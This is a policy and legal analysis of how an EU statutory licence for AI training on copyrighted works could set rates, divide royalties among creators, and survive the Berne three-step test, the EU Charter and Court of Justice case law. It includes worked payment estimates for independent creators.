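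## Setting the rate and sharing out the money

Even a creator with an undisputed claim cannot know what it is worth until someone has set a rate and decided how to divide the money. The rates proposed so far range from 1% to 30%, but they are hard to compare because they apply to different kinds of revenue. The rule for dividing the money can affect an independent creator's payment as much as the rate does.

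### Who would set the price

Peukert would leave the rate to an independent authority that weighs the interests of rightsholders, AI companies and users. It would need to know how much different kinds of data add to a model's value, how often companies retrain their models and how much of the royalties reaches creators. AI companies and collecting societies hold most of this information, so he suggests making them report it. He also suggests "data ablation" studies, in which researchers remove one kind of data, such as song lyrics, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

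A tribunal can instead review a price that someone else has proposed. In Germany, a collecting society publishes a tariff, and a company that considers it too high can take the dispute to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. This lets the creators' own organisation propose the first price, but the final price may remain uncertain for years.

Final-offer arbitration leaves more of the rate-setting to the two sides. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026) contains a draft resolution asking Council of Europe member states to make this kind of arbitration compulsory. The report is by the culture committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of national parliamentarians. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

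Suppose a society of illustrators asks an AI company for 10% of its revenue, the company offers 1%, and the arbitrator considers 4% fair. The arbitrator has to accept one of the offers unchanged and would probably choose 1%, because it is closer to 4%. If the society had asked for 6%, it would probably have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate offers, and often to settle before the arbitrator decides.

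The procedure in the report comes from Denmark, which based it on an Australian model. Either side can ask the culture minister to start arbitration if the other refuses to negotiate or breaks off talks, or if the talks seem unlikely to succeed. The other side must take part. The arbitrator considers what the content is worth to the platform, what it cost to produce, competition law and the wider interests of society. According to PACE, the Australian model got Meta and Google to negotiate.

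The draft resolution does not make clear whether creators could still refuse a licence altogether. Arbitration is probably aimed at reluctant technology companies, since the resolution also calls on governments to declare that the text and data mining exceptions do not cover AI training. But if either side can demand arbitration, an AI company could use it against an illustrators' society that does not want to license. The arbitrator would then impose both the licence and its price, which is close to a statutory licence.

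An illustrator would need a society to bring her case. The draft also asks governments to support collective licensing and to base payment on an independent valuation where creators cannot see the training data.

### Percentages and the revenue they apply to

Axel Voss, who drafted the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), wanted companies to pay 5% to 7% of global turnover as an interim fee. The figure appears in the report's explanatory statement, which gives the drafter's own views and which members do not vote on. The resolution contains no percentage and opposes a flat-rate payment for a global licence.

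Voss defends a flat rate partly to help rightsholders with little bargaining power. He argues that AI companies do not need everyone's content, so a slowly developing licensing market may leave these rightsholders out. He thinks the likely remedy is flat-rate fees or a stronger organisation to pool bargaining power, though he doubts that everyone would want either.

| Proposal | Rate | Revenue it applies to | Status |
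|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's levy | 1% to 5%, according to press reports | Revenue of companies that supply AI models in Europe | Starting point for discussion |
| Voss's interim fee | 5% to 7% | Global turnover | Not in the resolution |
| GEMA's licence | 30% | Net revenue of music AI providers | Proposed to companies in 2024 |
| India's mandatory licence | Not yet set | Global gross revenue | Government working paper |
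| Open Future's levy | Not yet set | EU revenue from supplying model access | Think tank proposal |

"Global turnover" could mean all of a company's sales or only its sales of AI. Suppose a search company has sales of €100bn, of which €5bn comes from AI. A 5% fee on all its sales would be €5bn, equal to all its AI sales. The same fee on its AI sales alone would be €250m.

It also matters whether the rate applies to worldwide or EU sales. If the company makes a fifth of its AI sales in the EU, 5% of its worldwide AI sales equals 25% of its EU AI sales. Charging on worldwide sales also works badly once other countries copy it, because ten countries that each charged 5% would together take half of the company's worldwide AI sales. If each country charged 5% of local sales instead, the total could not exceed 5% of worldwide sales.

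GEMA's 30% is high compared with the other rates, but it applies to services that generate music, whereas a general chatbot earns much of its revenue from code, office work and other tasks that have little to do with songs. GEMA represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, so a company that trains on recordings may have to pay performers and labels on top of the 30%.

The threshold royalty in Peukert's model, about half of revenue, depends on what the missing works cost to make, so it is not a rate of this kind.

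### India's mandatory licence

India has come closest to an official plan for a statutory licence. Its industry department published the plan as a working paper on 8 December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government to set up payment for AI training. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the plan reflects the recommendations of an eight-member committee, which rejected both a wider free exception and one for commercial text and data mining.

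According to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, the committee also rejected voluntary licensing. Developers would be allowed to train on any work they had lawful access to, and creators would not be able to opt out. Once a developer commercialised its system, it would pay a fixed share of its global gross revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training.

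BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes a government-appointed committee that would set the rate, and a collective that would have one member organisation for each class of works, such as music or literature. These organisations would pay both members and non-members, but only creators who register their works.

The *Policy Advisory* (2026) from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that a single official body cannot find the right royalty or split, because prices should emerge from the market. This objection carries less weight for creators whom no AI company would ever approach. The advisory's other concern, that the money may never leave the fund, affects them more directly. As an example, it cites a labour welfare fund of ₹52bn that the authorities collected but did not pay out.

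*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, by the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation at an Indian law school, objects to the rate-setting committee itself. It argues that rightsholders and developers would have too few seats and that a review every three years would be too slow for AI. It also criticises the lack of a minimum revenue threshold, since a start-up would owe royalties on its first sales, long before it made a profit.

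A more basic weakness is that Indian copyright law applies only in India. The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that a company could train its model abroad, owe nothing, and still sell it to Indian customers. The plan is also retroactive, but it requires lawful access only for future training. A company that had trained on pirated books could therefore make its past use legal by paying the ordinary royalty.

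A court ruling has since weakened the legal basis for the plan. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). The judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law that requires no payment. If higher courts agree, the plan would require payment for a use the law already allows, as an EU statutory licence would if Article 4 covers training.

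The judge also thought that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. That supports free training, but it equally supports the single mandatory licence in the working paper.

The committee promised a second paper by February 2026. It had not prepared one by 4 October and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). India therefore has no rate or payment record from which the EU could learn.

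### Rules for dividing the money

A fund would first have to divide its money between fields such as text, music and pictures. Dividing it by number of files would favour photographers over novelists, because a photographer may have thousands of pictures online and a novelist only a few books. Dividing it by volume of data would favour film. The ablation studies that Peukert suggests could be a better basis, since they would measure how much worse a model performs when a whole class of works is left out of its training data.

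The rule used to divide money within a field can change who gets the most. The table shows how different rules would divide €1,000 among three imaginary creators. A novelist has ten books, 20,000 visits a year to her website and €30,000 in annual income from her work. An illustrator has 300 drawings, 80,000 visits and €15,000. A blogger has 690 posts, 900,000 visits and €5,000.

| Rule | Novelist | Illustrator | Blogger |
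|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum per person | €333 | €333 | €333 |
| Equal sum per work | €10 | €300 | €690 |
| In proportion to visits | €20 | €80 | €900 |
| In proportion to income | €600 | €300 | €100 |

Paying each person an equal sum is the cheapest rule to run, but it gives someone who once posted a single drawing as much as a full-time illustrator. If each work earns an equal sum, a short blog post earns as much as a novel, and people are encouraged to split their work into small pieces and upload as many as possible.

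Visit counts measure what people read, but software can fake visits. Visits also fall when a chatbot answers a question and the reader never opens the page. If the money were shared out by visits, a blogger who lost half her readers to AI would also lose half her claim to it.

Paying by income has the same flaw, because an illustrator's share shrinks as she loses commissions to AI. A fund could use her income from before generative AI, but then creators who started later would have no claim. The main advantage of paying by income is that collecting societies already have income records for many of their members. For people who have never joined one, somebody would have to check tax returns or invoices.

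Good usage records do not settle how to share money fairly. Music streaming services can count every play, but Peukert notes that researchers disagree about which of two payment methods is fairer. Some services pool all subscription money and divide it according to each artist's share of total plays. Under the alternative, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that person played.

Grants avoid measurement but leave most creators with nothing. €1m shared equally among 100,000 illustrators would come to €10 each. The same money would pay for 200 grants of €5,000, enough for one illustrator in 500.

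### Paying by a work's influence on the model

In theory, the most accurate rule would pay for what each work contributed to the model. If v is the value of a model trained on a given set of works, the contribution of one work could be

contribution = v(all works) − v(all works except this one)

To measure one work's effect on a model exactly, a company would have to train the model again without that work, and repeat this for every other work. LAION's dataset would need one training run for each of its 5.85 billion pictures. Random differences between the runs would also be far larger than the effect of one picture.

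The formula can give the wrong answer even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose two nearly identical drawings have the same effect on a model when used in training. The model is worth €10 with either or both of them and nothing without them. Removing just one doesn't change the model's value, so the formula gives each drawing a contribution of zero, although the pair is worth €10.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging a work's contribution over every order in which the works could join the dataset. Whichever drawing comes first adds €10 and the other adds nothing, so each averages €5. But even ten works can join in more than 3.6 million orders, so nobody can calculate exact values for a real dataset.

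Researchers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one work had counted slightly more or less during training. These avoid retraining the model but can be unreliable for large models. A small change in the method may alter the ranking of works, so the ranking would be a poor basis for dividing money.

Finding training text that matches a model's output is easier than determining which text the model learned from. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches but needs the full training data. The institute publishes this data for its own models, while most companies keep theirs secret. A match also does not prove that the model learned the words from that passage, since the same phrase may appear on thousands of pages.

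STIM's music licence requires software from the company Sureel that links generated music to the songs used in training. Making these links is much easier for a catalogue of licensed songs with known owners than for material from the open web. Even with such a catalogue, a songwriter has to trust the software's estimate, because she cannot retrain the model to check it.

Peukert wants policymakers to consider automated tools before they give collecting societies a larger role. One of his examples is C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Such a record could help an illustrator prove that a drawing is hers, but it would not show how much a model relied on the drawing. He also writes that his study and Lucchi's both describe tracking individual works as unrealistic.

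Attribution is more promising for large groups of works. A test might show how much worse a model performs when trained without any poetry or any Estonian text, and a collecting society could then claim a share for that group. The society would still need another rule to divide the share among its members. Even with a perfect attribution method, an independent illustrator would receive almost nothing, because her 300 drawings make so little difference to a model.

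### What existing schemes measure and cost

Existing payment schemes rely on simple records, minimum thresholds and fixed shares. Public lending right, for example, pays authors when libraries lend their books. The British scheme pays a set amount per loan, but no author can receive more than £6,600 a year, and anyone due less than £1 gets nothing. The upper limit keeps bestselling authors from taking most of the money. The scheme works because libraries record what they lend, whereas outsiders have no comparable record of which works are used to train AI.

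Germany's VG WORT pays for texts on the open web, so its rules are a closer model for bloggers. A writer adds an invisible counter to the page and registers the text. To qualify for the regular payment, a text usually needs at least 1,800 characters and 1,500 visits in a year. A blogger with a hundred posts that each get 1,000 visits a year can therefore get nothing, while a blogger with one popular post gets paid. The threshold keeps costs down by excluding many of the writers who earn the least from their writing.

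France's private copying levy combines individual payments with grants. The law reserves 25% of the money for cultural projects and training. For music, authors get half of the rest, and performers and producers a quarter each. Before administrative costs, €100 would therefore provide €25 for grants, €37.50 for authors and €18.75 for each of the other two groups. An independent musician who writes, performs and produces her own songs has a claim as an author, a performer and a producer.

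It is harder to establish how much a society spends before it pays anyone. Peukert looked for cost data on 163 European collecting societies and reports finding them for 19, although he names only 18. Their costs averaged 10.1%. Most are large music and text societies in Western Europe. The list includes the visual artists' societies of France and Germany, ADAGP and VG Bild-Kunst, but he acknowledges that visual art is barely represented.

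The average also combines different measures. Where possible, Peukert used the cost ratio that a society publishes. Otherwise, he used the percentage it deducts before paying members, or divided its administrative spending by the money it collected. Societies that publish clear accounts may also be better run than those that do not. Peukert treats collecting societies as a second-best option and wants strict rules on their costs, disclosure and audits.

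None of these figures includes the cost of registering people who have never joined a collecting society. AI payments could involve millions of these people, each with a claim to a few euros.

### What an independent creator might receive

A simple formula gives the average payment per creator:

payment = R × r × (1 − c) × s ÷ N

The table lists the assumptions. None of them is a forecast, and the formula makes it easy to replace any of them.

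| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | AI companies' yearly revenue in the EU | €20bn | Round figure, since no official one exists |
| r | Royalty rate | 5% | Bottom of Voss's range and top of the reported range for Mistral |
| c | Administrative costs | 10.1% | Peukert's average |
| s | Creators' share after publishers, labels and others | 50% | The equal splits that Geiger cites |
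| N | People who claim | 8 million | Employment in the EU's cultural and creative sector |

The royalty raises €1bn. Administrative costs reduce it to €899m, and creators receive half of that, or €449.5m. Divided equally among 8 million people, this comes to about €56 each per year.

The number of claimants is one of the least reliable inputs. The European Parliament's figure of 8 million includes accountants and sales staff who would have no claim, but omits many bloggers and hobbyists who would have one. It also excludes creators outside the EU, who may have the same rights as Europeans.

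Suppose the fund instead pays in proportion to income from creative work. Creative incomes are very unequal, so assume that the best-paid 10% of claimants receive 70% of the money, the next 40% receive 25%, and the remaining half share 5%.

| Group | People | Share of the money | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-paid 10% | 800,000 | 70% | €393 |
| Next 40% | 3.2 million | 25% | €35 |
| Remaining 50% | 4 million | 5% | €6 |

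The median claimant is on the border between the two lower groups and would get between €6 and €35, compared with €56 under equal shares. If the society made no payments below €10, many people in the bottom half would receive nothing.

The next table returns to equal shares and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Equal payment per person |
|---|---|
| Rate of 1% | €11 |
| Rate of 7% | €79 |
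| Rate of 30%, as in GEMA's music licence | €337 |
| Creators receive two-thirds | €75 |
| Only 2 million people claim | €225 |
| Three-quarters of creators' money goes abroad | €14 |
| 5% of worldwide AI revenue, assumed to be €100bn | €281 |
| Administration costs €30 per claimant | €47.50 |

The two-thirds share matches the minimum that German law guarantees authors when a society collects statutory payments jointly for them and their publishers. The last row is a check on whether a cost of 10.1% is realistic. With a €1bn fund, that is less than €13 per person to cover the cost of registering and paying 8 million people. At €30 per person, roughly what the Anthropic settlement's administrator expected to spend per listed work, costs would rise to 24% of the fund.

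Doubling administrative costs from about 10% to 20% would lower payments by only 11%, so the rate and the number of claimants affect payments much more. Low participation would raise the payment to each claimant, but it would leave out most of the creators the licence is supposed to pay.

These results fit technology companies' warning to the US Copyright Office that a statutory licence would produce "only meager royalty payments", as reported by Complete Music Update. An illustrator who currently receives nothing would still be €56 better off under equal shares. To pay each of 8 million people €1,000 a year under the same assumptions, the fund would need 89% of AI companies' EU revenue. If the creators' €449.5m were paid as grants of €5,000, it would fund about 90,000 projects a year, enough for roughly one claimant in 89.

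## Whether the law allows a licence creators cannot refuse

A member state could not introduce a statutory licence for commercial AI training on its own, because EU law fixes the list of copyright exceptions that countries may make. The EU legislature could add an exception, but it would have to respect the international copyright treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The most serious objection would be that creators could not refuse the licence.

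### What a single country may do

A 2012 French law let a collecting society license digital editions of books published before 2001 that were no longer on sale. The national library listed these books in a public database, and the society gained the power to license a book six months after it was listed, unless the author had objected. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme, and in November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. The Court held that authors can consent by staying silent, but only if they actually know about the planned use and can prohibit it. France did not have to notify each author, so some might never have heard of the scheme.

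A national statutory licence for AI training would depart further from EU law than the French scheme did, because French authors could object. *Soulier and Doke* does not bind the EU legislature in the same way, since the French law failed because it matched none of the exceptions in the 2001 directive, and the EU can change that list. In 2019 the EU legislature created new rules for out-of-commerce works and let countries authorise extended collective licences.

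Press publishers' rights follow a similar pattern. The CJEU's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications to be* (2026) reports a May judgment on Italian law, under which countries may entitle publishers to fair remuneration when the publishers authorise an online service to use their articles. Advocate General Szpunar relied on that judgment in his November opinion on the Belgian law. According to the CJEU, he considers that publishers must remain able to refuse and that both sides must be free not to sign. On this view, a country may push the two sides to negotiate but may not leave the publisher with only a claim for money.

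### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows exceptions to the reproduction right only if they pass the three-step test. The test also appears in the WTO's TRIPS agreement and the WIPO Copyright Treaty, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Every breath you take is intertextual* (2025) explains, and the EU's 2001 directive repeats it. An exception must pass every step, and The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that judges should take the steps in order. Payment under a statutory licence counts mainly at the last step, so it cannot save an exception that fails an earlier one.

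The law must first limit a copyright exception to "certain special cases". In 2000 a WTO panel considered an American law that let most of the country's bars and restaurants, and almost half its shops, play broadcast music without paying. The panel thought this was far too many businesses for a special case. A licence for AI training would cover nearly every text and picture on the open web.

But the private copying exception is just as broad, covering almost every work and household, and it has survived. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the decisive factor is how precisely the law defines the purpose and scope of the use. A licence for "artificial intelligence" would be too vague, but a licence to copy lawfully accessible works to train generative models is much more definite. Unlike private copying, though, it serves commercial companies rather than individuals. Szpunar considers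 the current text and data mining exception a special case even when companies use it for training, which supports the broader reading.

An exception must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The WTO panel held that normal exploitation includes any use that has, or is likely to acquire, considerable economic or practical importance. Rightsholders can argue that hundreds of commercial deals show AI licensing already has that importance, and that a statutory licence would destroy this market for the works it covers.

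According to the Kluwer post, Senftleben replies that an illustrator who could not license a drawing for AI training would hardly notice the loss, because the drawing would earn only 17 cents from a $1bn budget for LAION's dataset.

The reply is weaker for books. HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence, which may well be more than an older novel earns them in bookshops over that time. A licence limited to the open web is therefore easier to defend than one that also covers books on sale, as Lucchi's would.

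*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also raises the difficulty that AI output may affect the normal exploitation of a work it can replace. A chatbot's close retelling of a news article is a clear case. It is much harder to identify which work's exploitation has suffered when a generator writes a new crime story that resembles no particular novel.

### Can payment make up for losing the right to refuse?

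Under the last step, an exception must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. According to the Kluwer post, a licence that gives authors no way to exclude uses they object to may fail this step, however much it pays them. The post cites Senftleben's view that even a broad exception can pass if the payment is adequate and authors can still opt out, although Senftleben's own proposal would not include opt-outs.

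Supporters have a good answer in the history of the Berne Convention. According to the official report of the 1967 conference that drafted the test, industrial companies might make a fairly large number of photocopies without unreasonable harm to authors, provided national law ensures equitable remuneration. The convention also lets countries impose compulsory licences for broadcasting and for new recordings of songs already on record. Authors cannot refuse either use, so removing the right to refuse does not always breach the convention.

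Paying creators does not always make unauthorised copying lawful. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against a Dutch private copying scheme that treated copies from legal and illegal sources alike, even though the levy was meant to compensate for both. India's plan to legalise past training on pirated books in return for the ordinary royalty would face the same objection in the EU.

The payment also has to be fair, which makes the cheapest version of Peukert's licence the hardest to defend in court. For private copying, the Court bases compensation on the harm to authors, whereas Peukert's royalty covers only the cost of the missing new works. Under that royalty, an illustrator could not refuse the use of her existing drawings and would not be paid for it, so she would be worse off than she is now.

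A small payment can be fair if the harm to the creator is also small. If training on a drawing costs its maker 17 cents in lost licence fees, the law may not require paying her much more than that. The amount would be higher if the harm also included commissions she loses to an image generator, but no court has settled whether it does.

Szpunar finds that the present exception passes this step too, even without payment. But according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he limits this finding by requiring companies to respect opt-outs and barring them from using obviously illegal sources or getting round technical barriers. A statutory licence would replace the opt-out with payment, so his conclusion only partly supports such a licence.

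### A narrow licence or a broad one

The EU faces a dilemma, according to a 2026 article in the *European Intellectual Property Review* (published in shorter form on the Kluwer Copyright Blog). A licence that covers only the copying needed for training has a fair chance of passing the test, but it leaves companies liable if the model later reproduces a work. A broader licence that also lets companies show the works to users could remove that risk, but it would probably fail the test because AI output could then compete directly with the originals.

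In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a claim by the German music society GEMA against OpenAI. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely word for word. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store individual texts. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that a memorised text is a copy even if it exists only as numerical values spread across the model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

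The Munich judges accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made to assemble and analyse training data, but not the copies that remain in the model. *Infringing AI* (2024) had drawn a similar distinction between copying for the analysis itself, which the exception permits, and later acts such as reproducing a work in an answer, which it does not. *Sustainable models content licensing for generative AI training*, a note by the law firm EIP, goes further than the judgment in taking it to suggest that training can fall outside the exception altogether.

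The EU could write a licence that falls between the two in the article. The table compares all three.

| What the company does | Narrow licence | Middle course | Broad licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies works to train a model | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Keeps memorised works inside the model | Not clearly permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Shows users a recognisable copy | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

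Permission to keep a memorised copy of a novel in a model's numerical values takes little from the novelist as long as the company stops the model from reproducing it, because nobody reads the novel in that form. The company would still be liable for recognisable copies in the model's answers. Technical measures cannot prevent all such copies, as the Kluwer post points out, but a company can reduce them by removing duplicates from the training data and filtering the answers before users see them.

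*Like Company v Google* gives some idea of how strict that liability might be. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, objects to Gemini's use of its news articles. Szpunar's opinion mainly concerns articles that the chatbot looks up to answer a question. According to the CJEU, he considers that a chatbot may retell the facts, but that its answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's wording and leaves the user with no need to read the original. Google would be responsible if such reuse were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively.

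If the judges applied a standard similar to Szpunar's to memorised works, a licence that does not cover output could be enough for a company with good filters. They might not, because his standard concerns press publishers' rights and retrieved articles, whereas the Munich court held OpenAI liable for what its own models had memorised.

The dilemma is worse for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. They distribute any memorised copies along with the model, and people who download it can remove the filters. These companies would need permission to distribute the model itself, and a licence limited to reproduction does not give that permission.

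The dilemma therefore holds for companies that want complete immunity, and partly for open models. It is less convincing for a chatbot provider that controls its own service. Narrowing the licence also does not help a creator who objects to training itself, because she cannot refuse under any of the three versions.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's second instalment therefore suggests that extended collective licences, which let creators withdraw, may be the most balanced compromise. These would work awkwardly under current law, because Article 4 means a national licence would be needed only for works whose creators had opted out. An illustrator who objected to all training would have to opt out and then withdraw from the licence as well. Another passage in the post describes the licence as available only for authors who have *not* opted out, which is probably a slip.

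Withdrawal may also come too late to have much effect. Spain's draft decree gave developers ten working days to stop using a withdrawn work but did not specify how they would remove it from a finished model. The post recommends shared technical systems through which AI companies could buy huge numbers of voluntary licences, modelled on the software that handles billions of tiny advertising transactions a day. Such systems would avoid the legal problem because everyone could refuse, but they would not increase the $51 that 300 drawings might earn.

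### Where the Google case stands

The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, heard *Like Company* on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google. The judges began deliberating after Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November and have not set a date for judgment. The opinion largely favours AI companies on training, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with its warning about chatbot answers.

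That part may have no immediate legal effect. Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions on training, partly because the publishers' right covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training. He also calls some of his views on training provisional. If the judges follow his advice, lawmakers drafting a licence will not know whether the Court thinks Article 4 already covers training. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) also urged the Court to be cautious in their May paper, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*.

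### Property rights under the Charter

Article 17 of the Charter protects property, expressly including intellectual property. The law may take property away only in the public interest and in return for fair compensation, but it may regulate how people use property as far as the general interest requires. A statutory licence looks more like regulating property than like taking it away, because an illustrator would still own her drawings and could stop a publisher from printing them, though she would lose control over their use in training.

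The Court has often held that intellectual property rights are not absolute. Any limit must still be proportionate, so the EU would have to show that a milder measure would not work about as well. The obvious alternative is an extended collective licence, which lets rightsholders withdraw. If only about 2% did so, AI companies' need for their works would probably not justify overriding every refusal.

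Peukert's best answer is that those who refuse may include large platforms with millions of pictures. Better evidence on this would strengthen the legal case as much as the economic one, but his model cannot provide it because it treats all missing works alike.

Defenders of the licence could add that the right to refuse is of little use to people who cannot bargain. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. He regards the assumption that publishers can bargain as the central one, and notes that no competition authority has found that they can. An illustrator with 300 drawings has even less bargaining power than a publisher. But this argument works only for creators who want to sell, because those who want no part in AI would lose the right they care about.

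An independent creator could not normally challenge an EU directive directly in the EU courts. She would have to sue in a national court and persuade it to ask the Court of Justice whether the directive is valid. That process could leave the licence's validity in doubt for years after companies had begun to rely on it.

### Registration as a condition of payment

The Berne Convention forbids countries from making the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on a formality, such as registering a work or printing a notice on it. A statutory licence would turn part of an author's exclusive right into a claim for money. If authors lost that claim because they had not registered, they would in effect need to register to have the right. The Indian plan, which pays only creators who register their works, is open to this objection.

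The ban protects only foreign works, so a country may demand more of its own authors. The United States, for example, makes them register their works before they sue. But a Spanish rule of this kind would treat Spanish illustrators worse than Brazilian ones, even though the law is meant to support European culture.

A collecting society needs a creator's name and bank details to pay them, and the Berne Convention probably allows it to ask for these. If a creator does not come forward, EU law generally lets the society treat the money as undistributable after three years, provided it has tried to find the owner. If the AI licence followed that rule, an illustrator who first heard of it in its second year could still claim for the first year. A scheme that paid only for drawings registered before a company used them would give her nothing for that first year, and would be much easier to challenge.

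Under the French scheme in *Soulier and Doke*, some authors who wanted to stop the digital use of a book had to prove that they alone held the rights. The Court cited the Berne Convention's ban on formalities and held that authors must be able to end the use without first supplying such proof. An opt-out from an extended licence would need to be similarly simple.

### Who owns the payment

Martin Luksan wrote and directed an Austrian documentary. His contract assigned most rights to the producer, who also claimed the statutory payments for private copying. Austrian law automatically gave a film's exploitation rights to its producer. In *Luksan* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that these rights belong to the director from the start, and that denying him those rights would deprive him of property the EU Charter protects. He could transfer the exploitation rights by contract, but he could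 not transfer the claim to private copying compensation, and Austrian law could not presume that he had.

The Court reached this result although the 2001 directive does not call the claim unwaivable. It reasoned that a country which introduces the exception must ensure that the people harmed receive the compensation. If a directive on AI training used the same term, "fair compensation", a translator who had sold all her rights could argue that the payment still belonged to her. She would not have to sue to establish this if the directive said expressly that the claim cannot be waived.

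In *Reprobel* (2015), a Belgian collecting society sought €49.20 from Hewlett-Packard for each multifunction printer the company sold, because people use such machines to copy protected works. Belgian law split the compensation for copying equally between authors and publishers. The Court objected to the publishers' half because the directive did not give publishers the reproduction right, and they had no duty to let authors benefit from the money, even indirectly.

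The EU changed the law in 2019 after publishers lost income in several countries. Member states may now choose to give a publisher a share, but not all, of the compensation for uses such as photocopying if the author has transferred or licensed the right to that publisher. A training licence that paid everything to "the relevant rightsholders", as Lucchi's model clause might, would be less favourable to authors than the existing rules on photocopying.

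A 2013 ruling also matters for creators who give their work away. In a dispute between VG WORT and makers of printers and computers, the Court held that an author's permission to copy does not affect the compensation owed under an exception. A programmer who released her code under an open licence would then still have a claim to an AI payment. Szpunar's view is that authors must remain able to authorise a use for free, but it concerns Belgium's online platforms, where permission is still necessary, so it may not apply to a statutory licence.

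### Training outside the EU

Poesen (2025) explains in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that EU rules on cross-border disputes start from the law of the place where the training happened. If a company trained its model in Texas, an illustrator in Lyon would have to rely on American law, including its fair use doctrine.

The AI Act appears to go further, because Recital 106 implies that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must follow EU copyright rules wherever the training took place. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, describes how this aim conflicts with the territorial nature of copyright. He thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create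 a duty on its own.

Memorisation could bring some training done abroad under EU law. If a model contains a copy of a song, as the Munich court held, a company that hosts the model in Germany has a copy in Germany. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, however, the English High Court found that a model trained on copyright pictures did not store them, and EIP notes that importing the model into the UK therefore did not infringe copyright. Even under the Munich ruling, only creators whose works the model has memorised would benefit, and most illustrators could not prove that it had memorised theirs.

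Szpunar's questions at the March hearing suggested another approach, in which training and output are viewed as one chain of acts. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, found this line of questioning particularly problematic. The opinion, however, examines training and chatbot answers separately.

A duty to pay on sale in the EU avoids most of these problems, because it does not depend on whether the copying in Texas infringed anything. EU legislation already applies to services based on their audience. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* gives as examples the Digital Services Act and the 2019 Directive's rules on press publishers and video platforms.

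The closest precedent for requiring payment from a company abroad is a case about blank discs. Opus, a German web shop, sold discs to Dutch customers without paying the Dutch private copying levy. In 2011 the Court held that the Netherlands had to ensure that authors were compensated even though the seller was abroad, because the harm arose where the customers lived. But those customers made their copies in the Netherlands. An AI company may do all its copying in Texas, so the EU would have to justify the charge by the company's sales in the EU or by the competition that European creators face from its output.

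The form of the charge would affect how easily it could become law. EU governments can usually adopt copyright legislation by qualified majority, but tax measures need the agreement of all 27. A payment that creators can claim through collecting societies resembles the existing copyright levies. A share of revenue that goes into a general fund, as Mistral and Creative Commons propose, looks more like a tax, so opponents could argue that a single government may veto it. The levy easiest to collect from foreign companies may therefore be harder to adopt if no individual creator can claim the money.
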